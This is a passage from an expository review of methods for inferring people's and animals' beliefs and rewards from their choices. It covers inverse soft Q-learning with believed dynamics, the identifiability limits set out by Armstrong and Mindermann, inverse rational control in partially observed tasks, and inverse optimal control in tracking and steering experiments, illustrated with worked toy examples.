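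An alternative is to ask people what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should collect people's expectations as numerical probabilities instead of assuming them. In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (2021), An, Hu and Xiao dropped the assumption of rational expectations and looked for restrictions under which choices can still identify both preferences and subjective beliefs. These restrictions take the place of survey answers, so the result is only as credible as the restrictions.

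In the bridge example, an accurate answer from the traveller would greatly reduce the number of trips the observer needs to watch. If the mistaken traveller says that 30 crossings in 100 end in a fall, and the observer knows b, the observer can work out L from her choices at a single prize. But the traveller who forgets the handrail would answer 5 in 100 and still act as though it were 30. Similarly, in the reaching experiments, people who knew they should ignore a clamped cursor still let their reaches drift. Reports are probably most useful for slow, deliberate choices, and the observer can check them by varying the prize, estimating q from the choices, and comparing that estimate with the reported one.

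### Teaching a belief

An experimenter can also try to set q. Let G be 10 and c be 4, and suppose both travellers learn that the true risk is 0.05. The fearful traveller already knew this and still takes the detour 88% of the time. The mistaken traveller now takes it 5% of the time, down from 88%. This contrast is larger than the one from changing the prize, and it needs only one prize and one detour. The observer can infer from the mistaken traveller's new choices that her L is 10, and then from her earlier choices that she used to believe the risk was 0.30.

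The lesson may only partly work. If the mistaken traveller is half convinced and her estimate moves to 0.175, she takes the detour 38% of the time. An observer who thinks she now believes 0.05 will infer an L of 60, six times its real value. The lesson might also change what she wants, for instance if a vivid account of the accident statistics makes falling seem worse. The observer can guard against the first problem by varying the prize after the lesson to measure the belief she adopted. The method works even if the lesson is false, as long as the observer knows what she believes afterwards.

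### Assuming that beliefs are nearly right

When none of these experiments is possible, the observer can rely on a prior. Using Wei and colleagues' prior, which favours beliefs that fit the recorded outcomes, the observer would conclude that each of our travellers was the fearful one.

Reddy and colleagues use a prior of a different shape. They assume that a person who takes one action expects the results of some action that really exists, perhaps a different one:

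B(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a)

Here a_int is the action the person would have chosen if they had understood the real dynamics, and f is the probability that they meant to do a_int when they did *a*. This model suits someone who has confused the left and right controls of a vehicle. It also rules out beliefs in impossible shortcuts, because the person can expect to reach only places that some real action leads to.

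The model can't represent the mistaken traveller's belief that her chance of falling is 0.30. Her real chance is 0.05 on the bridge and zero on the detour, so any mixture of the two actions gives a chance between 0 and 0.05. Before choosing a prior, the observer needs some idea of whether people are confused about which action does what or about how likely each result is.

### Whether there is a separate belief to find

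So far the observer has assumed that a person keeps beliefs and wants apart and combines them to make a choice. A person might instead have learned what to do by trial and error, without representing either one. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, devised a test for this. A prior in their sense is what experience has led someone to expect, and a cost function describes how bad each kind of error is. Metamers are different prior–cost pairs that call for the same best policy. (The word comes from colour vision, where different mixtures of light can look identical.)

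Our two travellers form such a pair when G is 10. Suppose the fearful traveller's bridge really changes to match the mistaken traveller's picture of it, so that the risk rises to 0.30 and a net lowers L to 10. Her best policy stays the same. But if she plans from separate estimates, she may well learn about the net before she learns about the risk. She would then act for a while on a q of 0.05 and an L of 10, and her detours would fall from 88% to 5% before climbing back. If she had only learned a policy from its results, she would have no reason to change it, because the bridge is worth the same on average as before. Her behaviour during the switch can show which kind of learner she is, since both kinds behave alike before it and long after it.

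The test supported the use of separate priors and costs in an interval timing task but not in a visuomotor rotation task. The second result fits the argument that errors with a rotated cursor change the policy directly, although failing to confirm one way of learning doesn't prove the other. If a person has learned only a policy, an estimate of B may not correspond to anything in that person.

### A limit that more data can't remove

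Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a much more general objection. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and false belief. If the planner can be anything, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. A person might want nothing and act from pure habit, or they might want the exact opposite of what they seem to want and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Watching them in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a strange enough planner can account for that behaviour too.

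Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short addition turns any sensible description into an absurd one, so absurd descriptions are always among the simplest. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible description must be longer than an absurd one because it has to record the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The formal result assumes a reasonable programming language, and the informal argument is a conjecture, but the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either.

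Reversing the signs of b, G, L and c in the bridge formula leaves the log-odds unchanged. The reversed values describe a traveller who hates the town, enjoys falling and climbing, and consistently chooses whatever she likes least. The designs in this section exclude her only because the observer has assumed that the traveller dislikes climbing. Under that assumption, a traveller who takes fewer detours as the climb gets steeper must be choosing what she prefers, and the observer can then separate q from L.

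Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and think that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. Experiments can test some of the assumptions behind the bridge calculation, such as whether q stays fixed as the prize grows, but not all of them at once. The observer could ask the traveller whether she likes climbing, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes she is trying to tell the truth.

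## Fitting believed dynamics to tasks whose rewards are known

If an observer knows what someone wants in one task, the person's choices there are evidence about what they believe. The observer can then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in another task. Reddy and colleagues built a two-stage method on this idea. People first perform training tasks with known rewards, and an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning estimates their believed dynamics B. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers the reward in a new task, using B in place of the true dynamics T.

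### From choices to expected outcomes

If a pilot fires a thruster expecting to hover and the craft falls, a standard program for learning dynamics can learn only from the fall. The only evidence that the pilot expected to hover is that they fired the thruster.

Inverse soft Q-learning uses the soft Q-function to infer what a person expects their actions to do from the actions they choose. Choices show how much better one action seems to the person than another. When the reward is known, the soft Bellman equation limits which beliefs about the dynamics could produce those differences.

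For example, suppose an observer watches the mistaken traveller, who thinks the bridge is riskier than it is, choose a route with two different prizes, G. The observer knows that she loses 10 if she falls (so L is 10) and 4 if she takes the detour. Her log-odds of taking the detour are 2 with the smaller prize and 5 with the larger.

| | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the detour | 6 | 16 |
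| Value of the bridge implied by her choices | 4 | 11 |
| Value of the bridge if she believes q is 0.05 | 9 | 18.5 |
| Value of the bridge if she believes q is 0.30 | 4 | 11 |

If the observer first guesses that q, her believed chance of falling, is 0.05, the bridge's calculated value is too high by 5 in one task and by 7.5 in the other. Raising the guess to 0.30 removes both errors, and the observer can make this correction without ever seeing her fall.

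In a longer task, the value of an action also depends on later choices, so the observer has to fit many values together. Each task *i* has its own reward R_i and its own soft Q-function Q_i, but all the tasks share B. The soft Bellman error measures how far a proposed Q_i is from the values that B and R_i imply:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ B(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

Ideally, the observer would find the Q-functions and the B that make the recorded choices most probable, subject to δ_i being zero for every task, state and action. Reddy and colleagues solve an easier problem. They minimise

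−Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum covers the recorded choices, and the second covers every task, state and action. The constant ρ sets how heavily the fit penalises Bellman errors. B appears only in the second sum, so the choices influence B only through the Q-functions.

Herman and colleagues' joint method solves the soft Bellman equation again each time it changes the parameters. The penalty avoids this, which makes larger problems manageable. Economists face the same choice. Rawat and Rust describe a nested method that solves the equation for each trial set of parameters. They also describe an alternative, proposed by Su and Judd in 2012, that treats the equation as a constraint. With a fast solver, the two methods take about the same time.

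The penalty is also a weakness. In the grid simulations ρ was 0.002, so a Bellman error of 1 at a single state and action adds only 0.001 to the loss. The Q-functions can therefore fit quirks in the recorded choices, and B has to be fitted to Q-functions that no consistent planner would have. In the published reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the penalty method inefficient and unstable. Another pointed out that it turns a constraint into a second objective, and that it was optimistic to assume the error could reach zero.

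### Continuous states

When states are continuous, such as positions and velocities, the Bellman errors can't be summed over all of them. Reddy and colleagues instead check the Bellman equation at states that a random policy visits in the real environment. But a craft that fires its thrusters at random may rarely reach the slow, level approach that a careful pilot is trying to make, in which case little keeps the Q-functions and B consistent in the states that matter most to that pilot.

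They also assume that the person expects each action to have only one result, which replaces an average over next states with a single term. The observer can then represent a pilot who expects too little drift, but not our traveller, who thinks the bridge fails 30% of the time. A reviewer objected that people seem to take uncertainty into account.

### The false answer that one task allows

The main test was a 7-by-7 grid in which a simulated user used four buttons to try to reach a target square. The reward included a large bonus for reaching the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid, and a smaller bonus for getting closer. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, which gave 49 tasks.

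Suppose the observer sees only one task, with the target in the top right corner, and the user always presses "up" from a certain square. If the fitted model has every button lead straight to the target, as Reddy and colleagues warn it may, no press is a mistake. But this model predicts the choices poorly, because it makes all four buttons equally valuable, and a soft-optimal user would then press "up" only 25% of the time.

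A modified version, in which "up" leads straight to the corner and the other buttons lead somewhere worse, is more misleading. Under this version the user should nearly always press "up", which fits the record about as well as the truth does, but the version is wrong about how far a press moves the user.

The target then moves to the square just above the user, who presses "up" again. Someone who expected "up" to lead to the corner would have no reason to press it, so the better explanation is now that the user expects it to move them one square. Putting the target on the left then shows which button the user thinks moves left.

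Still, a full table of beliefs for this grid has 9,408 free numbers, and one task supplies 147 independent choice proportions. An observer would need at least 64 tasks to identify an arbitrary table, but the grid has only 49 tasks. The simulations could succeed with fewer because the users had simple beliefs, in which every press led to one adjacent square.

### When the action-intent prior helps

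Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is the action-intent prior, which assumes that a person taking an action expects the real result of some available action, perhaps a different action from the one they took. On the grid, this reduces the number of free parameters from 9,408 to 588, which four tasks could in principle identify.

To test the algorithm, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the users' controls. For one user, the scrambling was the same everywhere, so "left" might always move them down. For another, it could vary between squares, so "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Each user acted according to what they believed the buttons did. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations per training task, and the researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds.

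As the number of tasks grew, the estimates more accurately predicted which square users expected to reach next. Uniform scrambling was much easier to learn, and the prior improved accuracy there. When the scrambling varied by square, the prior had mixed effects. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the prior helps less when beliefs are far from reality. That can't be the full explanation, because their formula allows the intended action to differ by square and so can represent both kinds of scrambling exactly. The difficulty may lie in the data or the optimisation.

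The prior is certain to mislead when the person expects an effect that no real action can produce. Reddy and colleagues' second simulation includes such a user, although they didn't apply the prior there. The user moves a point around a square with sides of length 1. Each key press changes the point's velocity by 0.01, and the point keeps moving, but the user thinks each press moves the point by 0.01 and that it then stops. If the point starts at rest and the user presses "right" ten times, the user expects it to move 0.1, but it moves 0.45 and is still travelling at 0.1 per step.

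A real key press changes the position only on the next step, so no real action produces the result the user expects. An observer with the action-intent prior would rule out the user's actual belief before looking at any data.

Without the prior, the algorithm recovered this user's beliefs. Reddy and colleagues gave it 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets and checked the Bellman equation along 500 random paths. They described the believed dynamics with eight numbers between 0 and 1. The fit put velocity carry-over at 0, a key's direct effect on position at 1, and its effect on velocity at 0, matching the user's beliefs. Although this test is demanding for the approximations, it favours the method because the user followed the assumed choice rule and the eight-number model included their exact beliefs.

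### Passing the beliefs to a reward learner

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether a recovered B helps infer an unknown reward, using the same grid and uniformly scrambled user. Suppose "left" actually moves the user down. A user who wants to reach a square on the left keeps pressing "left" and moves towards the bottom edge. An observer who assumes the user knows the controls concludes that the user wants to go down.

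Three methods tried to infer the reward from such misguided demonstrations, each allowing a separate reward for every square:

- Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the user knew T.
- A variant of Herman and colleagues' method estimated the reward and B together.
- Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning used the B that inverse soft Q-learning had already recovered from tasks with known rewards.

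To score each method, Reddy and colleagues found the best policy for its inferred reward and measured how much true reward that policy collected, over ten tasks with ten random seeds each. The method that used the recovered B learned accurate rewards, and the one that assumed T failed. The joint estimator did better than a random policy but much worse than the method that used the recovered B.

The comparison with the observer who assumes T shows how much damage a false assumption about beliefs can do. The comparison with the joint estimator is harder to interpret because the two methods had different information. If a user always presses "left", a joint estimator can't tell whether they want to go left and think the button moves left, or want to go down and know that it moves down. The two-stage method could tell these apart because it had training tasks with known rewards. Its advantage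 reflects this extra information as well as the algorithm, and a joint method given the same training tasks might have closed much of the gap.

One reviewer objected that comparing the method only with standard inverse reinforcement learning was unfair, and asked for a method that learned beliefs and rewards together. The published paper includes one, which answers part of the objection. The reviewer also argued that people who misunderstand the dynamics will usually adapt their rewards to that misunderstanding. If so, a reward learned with B might not carry over once someone corrects the person's beliefs.

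The score also doesn't show how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, since different rewards can lead to the same policy. All the demonstrators were simulated. When Reddy and colleagues studied people playing the Lunar Lander game, they tested whether B could help them land, not whether it could reveal an unknown reward. A reviewer suggested adding a task such as hovering, where the observer would have to infer the new goal from people's play.

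### Getting a person to want the specified reward

A simulated user maximises whatever reward the programmer supplies. One reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to do the same outside a game, with the kind of randomness the model assumes. Experimenters can tell people which target to reach, but people in the reaching experiments also had their own preferences about the path.

Competitive games come closest to a solution, because the observer can assume that players want to win. But in the study of tennis serves that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers still had to restrict the form of the server's beliefs. The assumed reward is also only an approximation if players sometimes save energy or hold back a favourite serve for a later game.

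Designers often add rewards for progress, which a person may not care about. Some of these are harmless, such as the potential-based shaping that Rawat and Rust discuss, which changes rewards without changing the best choices. One form adds γh(s′) − h(s) for a step from s to s′, where h assigns a number to each state and is zero where the task ends. This lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, h(s), whatever the person believes about the dynamics, so someone who ignores the bonus chooses the same way as someone who wants it. A penalty for every moment spent tilted doesn't generally have this form, so the observer could mistake a pilot's indifference to tilt for a belief that the craft will right itself.

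Observing several tasks can reveal that the specified reward is wrong. Suppose the observer tells the fearful traveller that a fall costs 10 points, and assumes that L is 10. She knows the true risk is 0.05, but her own L is 110. With a prize of 10, the observer infers from her choices that she believes the risk is 0.30. With a prize of 20, the observer infers 0.22. She should hold the same belief in both tasks, so the observer can tell by comparing the two estimates, but not from either one alone, that something in the model is wrong.

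The estimate also depends on how random the observer assumes the traveller's choices are. If the mistaken traveller is half as consistent as the observer assumes, then with a prize of 10 and a detour penalty of 4, the observer would estimate her q as 0.25 instead of 0.30. Varying the payoffs would let the observer estimate her consistency too, but Reddy and colleagues' choice rule fixes it in advance.

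### Fixed beliefs and small models

The method also assumes that B stays the same throughout the demonstrations. The reviewer who asked about specified rewards wondered why a user who can see the controls misbehaving would keep the same beliefs about them. Reddy and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive. The motor experiments give this some support, because the implicit response to a mirrored cursor stays wrong despite practice. But Golub and colleagues' monkey revised its internal model within a few hundred trials, so a single B fitted to all those trials would not have matched the monkey's beliefs at any point.

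The reviewer suggested that the user might instead know the true dynamics but be unable to choose the right button in time. The fitted dynamics would then reflect the user's slips rather than their beliefs. An experimenter could test this by slowing the task down, since a false belief should still produce the error when the user has time to think.

Reddy and colleagues say their continuous tasks used at most seven parameters for the believed dynamics, although their appendix lists eight for the moving point. Either number is very small for a model of everyday physics. They acknowledge that a larger model would need better ways to rule out false answers. It would probably also need more data, and people supply far less than simulations do. Each Lunar Lander player gave 45 demonstrations, while the simulated moving-point test used 49,000.

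The reviewers also proposed a simpler way to learn intended actions. The observer could work out what a well-informed person would do in each state and match that to the button the person actually pressed. If someone presses "left" whenever the best move is up, "left" probably means up. This method avoids fitting Q-functions with a penalty, but it is ambiguous when several moves are equally good, as they often are on a grid. It also fails when a false belief changes the whole plan, as with the mistaken traveller, who knows which path is which but takes the detour because she fears the bridge.

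### Work that followed

Later researchers have kept different parts of this approach. Reddy's thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), presents the work alongside a study of users who misinterpret what they observe, in which the assistant changes what users see to make their belief state more accurate. Another part of the thesis relies less on detailed models of the user and instead learns from human feedback how to adjust the user's actions. *IQ-Learn*, by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the similar name "inverse soft-Q learning" for a method that imitates experts, which can cause confusion.

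In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) keep the training tasks with known rewards but drop the model of beliefs. They train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether a person errs because of a false belief, poor planning or clumsy movement. In one simulated robot task, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never picked up the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward still closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward.

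This flexibility takes a lot of data. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a version where the demonstrator circled the wrong place, cutting the number of tasks to 80 reduced the score from 78% to 50%. Programs generated all the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with the variety of errors humans make.

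It also can't separate people who behave identically. If half of the training travellers are fearful and half are mistaken, and the network's data covers only their behaviour with a prize of 10, its best prediction is the average L of 60, which is wrong for everyone. Its predictions also rely on people at test time behaving like those in training, so it can't predict what the mistaken traveller would do after learning the true risk. An observer with separate estimates of B and the reward could do so by replacing the believed risk of 0.30 with the true risk of 0.05 and planning again.

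*RENEW* (2026) learns dynamics from people's judgements instead of their actions. People choose the more realistic of two short sequences of events, and the program adjusts its dynamics to make the chosen sequence more probable. The question has to be about realism because someone who was asked which sequence is better might choose one in which a robot passes through a wall, since it reaches the goal sooner.

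*RENEW* uses these judgements to correct a machine's model of the world, so it relies on people's physical intuitions being right. If people share a mistaken intuition about inertia, the same procedure would recover their belief instead of the true dynamics. That would be a fault in a robot's world model, but it could help an observer estimate B without first getting anyone to pursue a specified reward. The observer would still need to check that people plan with the dynamics they judge to be realistic, because some do not, such as the traveller who forgets the handrail.

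## Inverse rational control when the world is only partly observed

Reddy and colleagues assumed that a person can see the state of the task, such as where a craft is and how fast it is moving. But people and animals often can't see what matters to them. A monkey doesn't know whether a closed box contains food, and a person crossing a dark room has to keep track of where they are. People and animals in these situations act on their belief state, the probabilities they assign to possible current states of the world, and an observer can't see those probabilities either.

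The usual model of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. It takes the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary decision process and adds observations. O(o | s) is the probability of observing *o* in state *s*, and the actor sees only *o*. Its belief state b(s) sums up everything it has seen and done. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

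b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ B(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the possible present states and uses the believed dynamics B to predict the next state. The actor then uses O to weight each possible next state by how likely the observation was in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The actor plans by treating each belief state as an ordinary state, with a value Q(b, a) for each action, and these values also depend on B.

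### One false number, two errors

Suppose a monkey can get food by pressing a button on a box. The food has a reward of 1, and the effort of each press has a reward of −0.5. An empty box refills with probability 0.1 per minute, but the monkey thinks this probability is 0.3. The food stays in the box until the monkey takes it.

Three minutes after the monkey empties the box, the true chance that the box holds food is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27. The monkey believes the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, so it presses. It expects to gain 0.16 but on average loses 0.23. An observer who assumes that the monkey knows the refill rate will conclude that a press costs it less than 0.27, which is about half the true cost.

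New evidence doesn't remove the error. Suppose the box has a light that is twice as likely to be red when the box holds food as when it is empty, and the monkey sees red. The true chance of food rises to 0.43, still too low to justify a press, while the monkey's estimate rises to 0.79.

Now suppose the monkey looks inside and sees that the box is empty. Its belief state is correct, but it still has to decide whether to wait three minutes or give up. It waits, because it expects a 0.66 chance of food when it presses. The false refill rate, which earlier distorted the monkey's estimate of whether the box held food, now distorts its plan.

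### Finding the task that the actor seems to be solving

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal does the best it can in the task it thinks it faces. That task has unknown parameters θ, such as how fast food appears, how reliable the cues are and how much effort each action takes. The real task has parameters φ, which the experimenter knows. For any θ, a computer can work out how a good planner would behave, and so how probable the animal's recorded actions are. Inverse rational control searches for the θ that makes those actions most probable.

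In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Pitkow describes this as a contest among artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different world. The researchers give all the agents the animal's real task and see which one behaves most like the animal.

The idea has a predecessor in psychology, Bayesian theory of mind. Rawat and Rust describe the theory as a model of how people explain one another's behaviour by treating others as planners who may have false beliefs about a partly hidden world. Wu and colleagues say that earlier models of this kind estimated what someone wanted but not the dynamics they believed in, and kept the hidden facts fixed. Modelling food that comes and goes requires letting the hidden facts change.

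### Two boxes and one simulated forager

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated forager with two boxes. Food appeared in each box and disappeared again at random, and a coloured light gave an unreliable clue to whether any was there. The forager could press a button, move, or stay where it was. Each press cost 0.3 and each move 0.2, while resting midway between the boxes earned 0.2. Food was worth 1. They gave the forager false beliefs about the boxes:

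| Chance per time step | Real boxes | Forager's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The forager also thought that the colours were somewhat more informative than they were.

The observer saw the same colours as the forager, but not its belief states. Wu and colleagues estimated these together with θ by expectation maximisation, the alternating method that Golub and colleagues used for internal model estimation:

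1. Divide the believed chance of food in each box into a limited number of levels. Using the current guess at θ, solve for the soft-optimal policy at every combination of levels.
2. In the expectation step, work out how probable each sequence of belief states is, given the colours, the actions and the current θ.
3. In the maximisation step, use gradient ascent to change θ so that those sequences and the recorded actions become more probable.
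4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

The likelihood can't fall from one round to the next, but it may reach only a local maximum.

If the forager updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the observer could calculate them for any given θ and wouldn't need the expectation step. But Wu and colleagues let beliefs drift at random between neighbouring levels, so the observer can estimate only how likely each level is. The maximisation step adds up two terms over the record:

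Σ log P(b′ | b, a, o; θ) + Σ log π(a | b; θ)

The first term depends on the believed dynamics and the reliability of the cues, and the second depends on the costs as well. The observer has to infer the belief states partly from the actions, so the first term doesn't provide separate evidence about belief, and choices are still the only evidence about what the forager thinks.

False beliefs about the rates and an unusual cost of pressing affect those choices somewhat differently. Three steps after emptying box 1, ignoring the colours, the forager estimates the chance of food at 0.44, when the true chance is 0.37. After twelve steps, its estimate is 0.66 and the true chance is 0.70. The forager therefore overestimates the chance at first and slightly underestimates it later, whereas a higher cost of pressing makes every press less attractive by the same amount. The observer can use this difference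 only if the forager opens boxes after a range of delays.

Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of data to recover parameters close to the forager's own. They then built a second forager from the estimates. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses. They attribute the remaining differences in the parameters to the limited data.

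As the bridge example showed, similar behaviour isn't enough to establish that the observer has separated belief from reward. Wu and colleagues write in their caption that a higher cost of pressing compensates for the mismatched rates. They also describe the expected disappearance rates there as lower than the real ones, although the values in their text are higher. A stricter test would be to change the rewards and see whether the second forager still behaves like the first.

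*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), the fuller paper, adds a way to look for the estimated beliefs in brain activity. Once an observer has estimated how hopeful an animal is about each box at each moment, they can check whether neural activity represents those estimates, changes as the beliefs should change and predicts the next action. This is useful because researchers can't directly observe an animal's belief about a closed box to compare it with the recordings. But the paper's behaviour and neural activity both came from simulated agents, so the results don't establish that real brains work this way.

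### One controller for a whole family of tasks

Solving for the best policy again after every change to θ is manageable with two boxes and a few levels of belief, but too slow when positions, speeds and actions are continuous. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* by training a single controller that takes θ as an input.

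The controller consists of two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes a belief state and θ and chooses an action, and the critic estimates how good that action is in the long run. Each training episode uses a new θ, so training covers the whole family of tasks. To keep the beliefs manageable, Kwon and colleagues represent them with an extended Kalman filter, which stores only a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. They compared this with a more flexible method and found the approximation reasonable for their task.

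After training, the observer can ask how a good planner would act under any θ without solving the task again. One difficulty remains. In the two-box task the observer saw every cue, but here the noise is in the subject's own senses. The observer knows where the subject was but not what it perceived. Kwon and colleagues therefore sample 50 plausible sequences of perceptions and beliefs, and raise the average over those samples of

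Σ [log O(o | s; θ) + log π(a | b; θ)]

They then draw new samples with the improved θ and repeat.

They tested the method on a task in which a "firefly" flashes on the ground of a virtual plain and disappears. The subject has to steer to where it was and stop close by. The ground's texture creates optic flow, the pattern of image motion caused by moving through a scene. Optic flow reveals how fast the subject is moving, but the texture keeps changing, so it provides no landmarks. The subject has to add up its own movements to know where the firefly is.

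Kwon and colleagues used 500 trials of about 5 to 15 steps each to recover parameters that closely matched those of the simulated subjects. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials, so four times as much data would about halve it. This amount of data is realistic because monkeys and people can do hundreds of trials.

The simulated subjects were rational in exactly the sense that the method assumes, but real subjects may not be. The controller's policy may also be poor for some values of θ. If it is poor for the correct θ, the search could choose the wrong one. Researchers could check for this by solving a few cases with a slower, more exact method.

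### Monkeys and people with joysticks

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied inverse rational control to real monkeys steering with a joystick. Chen reports that the fitted model reproduced their behaviour well. From the model, Chen found that the monkeys changed how much weight they gave to what they saw when the controls responded unexpectedly, and that they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

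Reward could explain the second finding, but a monkey that distrusts its ability to turn would also put less effort into reaching targets at the side. The model has separate parameters for these explanations, and an experimenter could check them by giving larger rewards for side targets. The conference abstract doesn't report the number of monkeys or a measure of fit, so it is early evidence that the method works on animals but doesn't show that the method recovers their beliefs.

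The weight on vision matters for estimating B. Suppose full tilt of the joystick moves a person at 3 metres per second, but she expects 2. She gives equal weight to this expectation and to optic flow, which shows her true speed, so she estimates her speed at 2.5. To reach a firefly 6 metres away, she steers for 2.4 seconds and stops at 7.2 metres. A second person who expects 2.5 and ignores optic flow stops at the same place. An observer who assumes that both know how fast the joystick moves them will conclude that they like to stop beyond the target.

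An experimenter can tell them apart by making the ground texture sparser. If the first person then gives optic flow a weight of only 0.2, she estimates her speed at 2.2 and stops at about 8.2 metres, while the second still stops at 7.2. Experimenters have done this with both monkeys and people, and have also changed the joystick's gain and added false optic flow that pushed the subject off course. Both species relied on optic flow to steer.

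People nevertheless keep misjudging the controls. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) varied from trial to trial whether the joystick mostly controlled speed or acceleration. People steered to a remembered target using sight, the sense of balance or both. They failed to adapt fully, and a biased estimate of the control dynamics explained their errors well. Constant sensory feedback therefore wasn't enough to correct B. An observer could easily have mistaken the errors for a dislike of long journeys or carelessness about accuracy.

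In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues used inverse rational control to compare beliefs and costs in a similar steering task. One difference they report is in how autistic people estimate their turning speed. A fitted parameter like this can suggest where to look for the source of an unusual movement, but it can't be treated as a measurement of what someone perceives without a separate test of perception.

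### What people believe about a moving target

More detailed results on people come from a simpler task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2022) analyses recordings of people following a wandering blob with a cursor. Inverse optimal control means working out the costs or beliefs behind a controlled movement. The paper's version assumes linear dynamics, bell-shaped noise and costs that grow with the square of the error and of the effort. These assumptions give exact formulas for the best estimate of the target's position and the best movement.

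At each moment, the person predicts where the target will be and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K is larger when the person thinks the target moves a lot and smaller when their vision is noisy. A second formula turns the estimate into a movement, which is smaller for people who are more averse to effort.

Suppose the target typically jumps by 1 unit per step, and a person whose visual noise is also 1 knows this. Her K is 0.62. If she thought the target typically jumped by only 0.5, her K would be 0.39, and she would follow it more sluggishly. A person with correct beliefs but twice the visual noise would also have a K of 0.39. The person with the false belief and the person with noisier vision would follow the target in the same way on average, but visual noise would make the second person's estimate jitter twice as much. The observer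 can use this extra jitter to distinguish poor eyesight from a false belief, provided they can also distinguish it from jitter caused by an unsteady hand.

Straub and colleagues compared four models. The first has only visual noise. The second adds noise in the movement and in seeing the cursor, and the third adds a penalty for effort. In the fourth, people can also be wrong about how the target moves. They may misjudge the size of its jumps, or believe it has a velocity that carries over from one moment to the next. The target had no such velocity, so a person who believed it did would tend to overshoot.

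On simulated data, leaving out a factor distorted the estimates of the others. The two models without effort costs overestimated visual noise because they could only attribute slow responses to poor vision. With only two minutes of simulated tracking, the full model's 95% interval for visual noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value.

The main human data came from three people who had followed blobs of six different widths. The model that allowed for false beliefs predicted their movements best for all three, even after a correction for its extra parameters. Straub and colleagues also compared the timing of simulated and real responses, and found a correlation of 0.86 for this model and 0.61 for the model with only visual noise. For two of the three people, the fit included a belief that the target had a velocity.

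The same people also took a standard test of judging which of two blobs was further to one side, which provides an independent check that most studies of belief and reward lack. In the five clearer conditions, the full model's estimate of visual noise averaged 2.39 times the standard test's, compared with 3.46 times for the vision-only model. In the faintest condition, the full model's estimate was 4.40 times the test's. The full model is therefore an improvement, but something it leaves out still raises its estimates. Straub and colleagues suggest that people may stop trying to follow very faint targets, or may take longer to gather visual information about them.

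The missing factor could affect the estimated beliefs too. If a person's arm tends to keep moving in its current direction, the cursor will overshoot much as it would if they expected the target to keep going. A model that omits the arm's momentum might account for the overshoot with a belief about the target. Straub and colleagues could test the belief more directly by briefly hiding the target and asking people to point to where they expect it to reappear.

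Their other data also support the model with false beliefs, though less uniformly. It did best for two of the three people who tracked a target with a finger, but a model with effort costs and correct beliefs did better for the third. The comparison also favoured false beliefs in recordings of one person, two monkeys and a marmoset following optic flow with their eyes.

### Other costs, other movements

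*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a related method that allows for noise that grows with the size of a signal, as it does in human movement. The method recovers the costs behind a movement such as a reach. The paper distinguishes two inference problems: the actor doesn't know the exact state of the world, and the experimenter doesn't know what the actor perceived.

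Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to nonlinear movements and to recordings that don't include the actor's commands. Their method separates perceptual uncertainty from the costs of behaviour, even when people act partly to gain information. For example, someone may take an indirect route because it gives a better view. An observer who ignored perception would conclude that the person simply liked that route.

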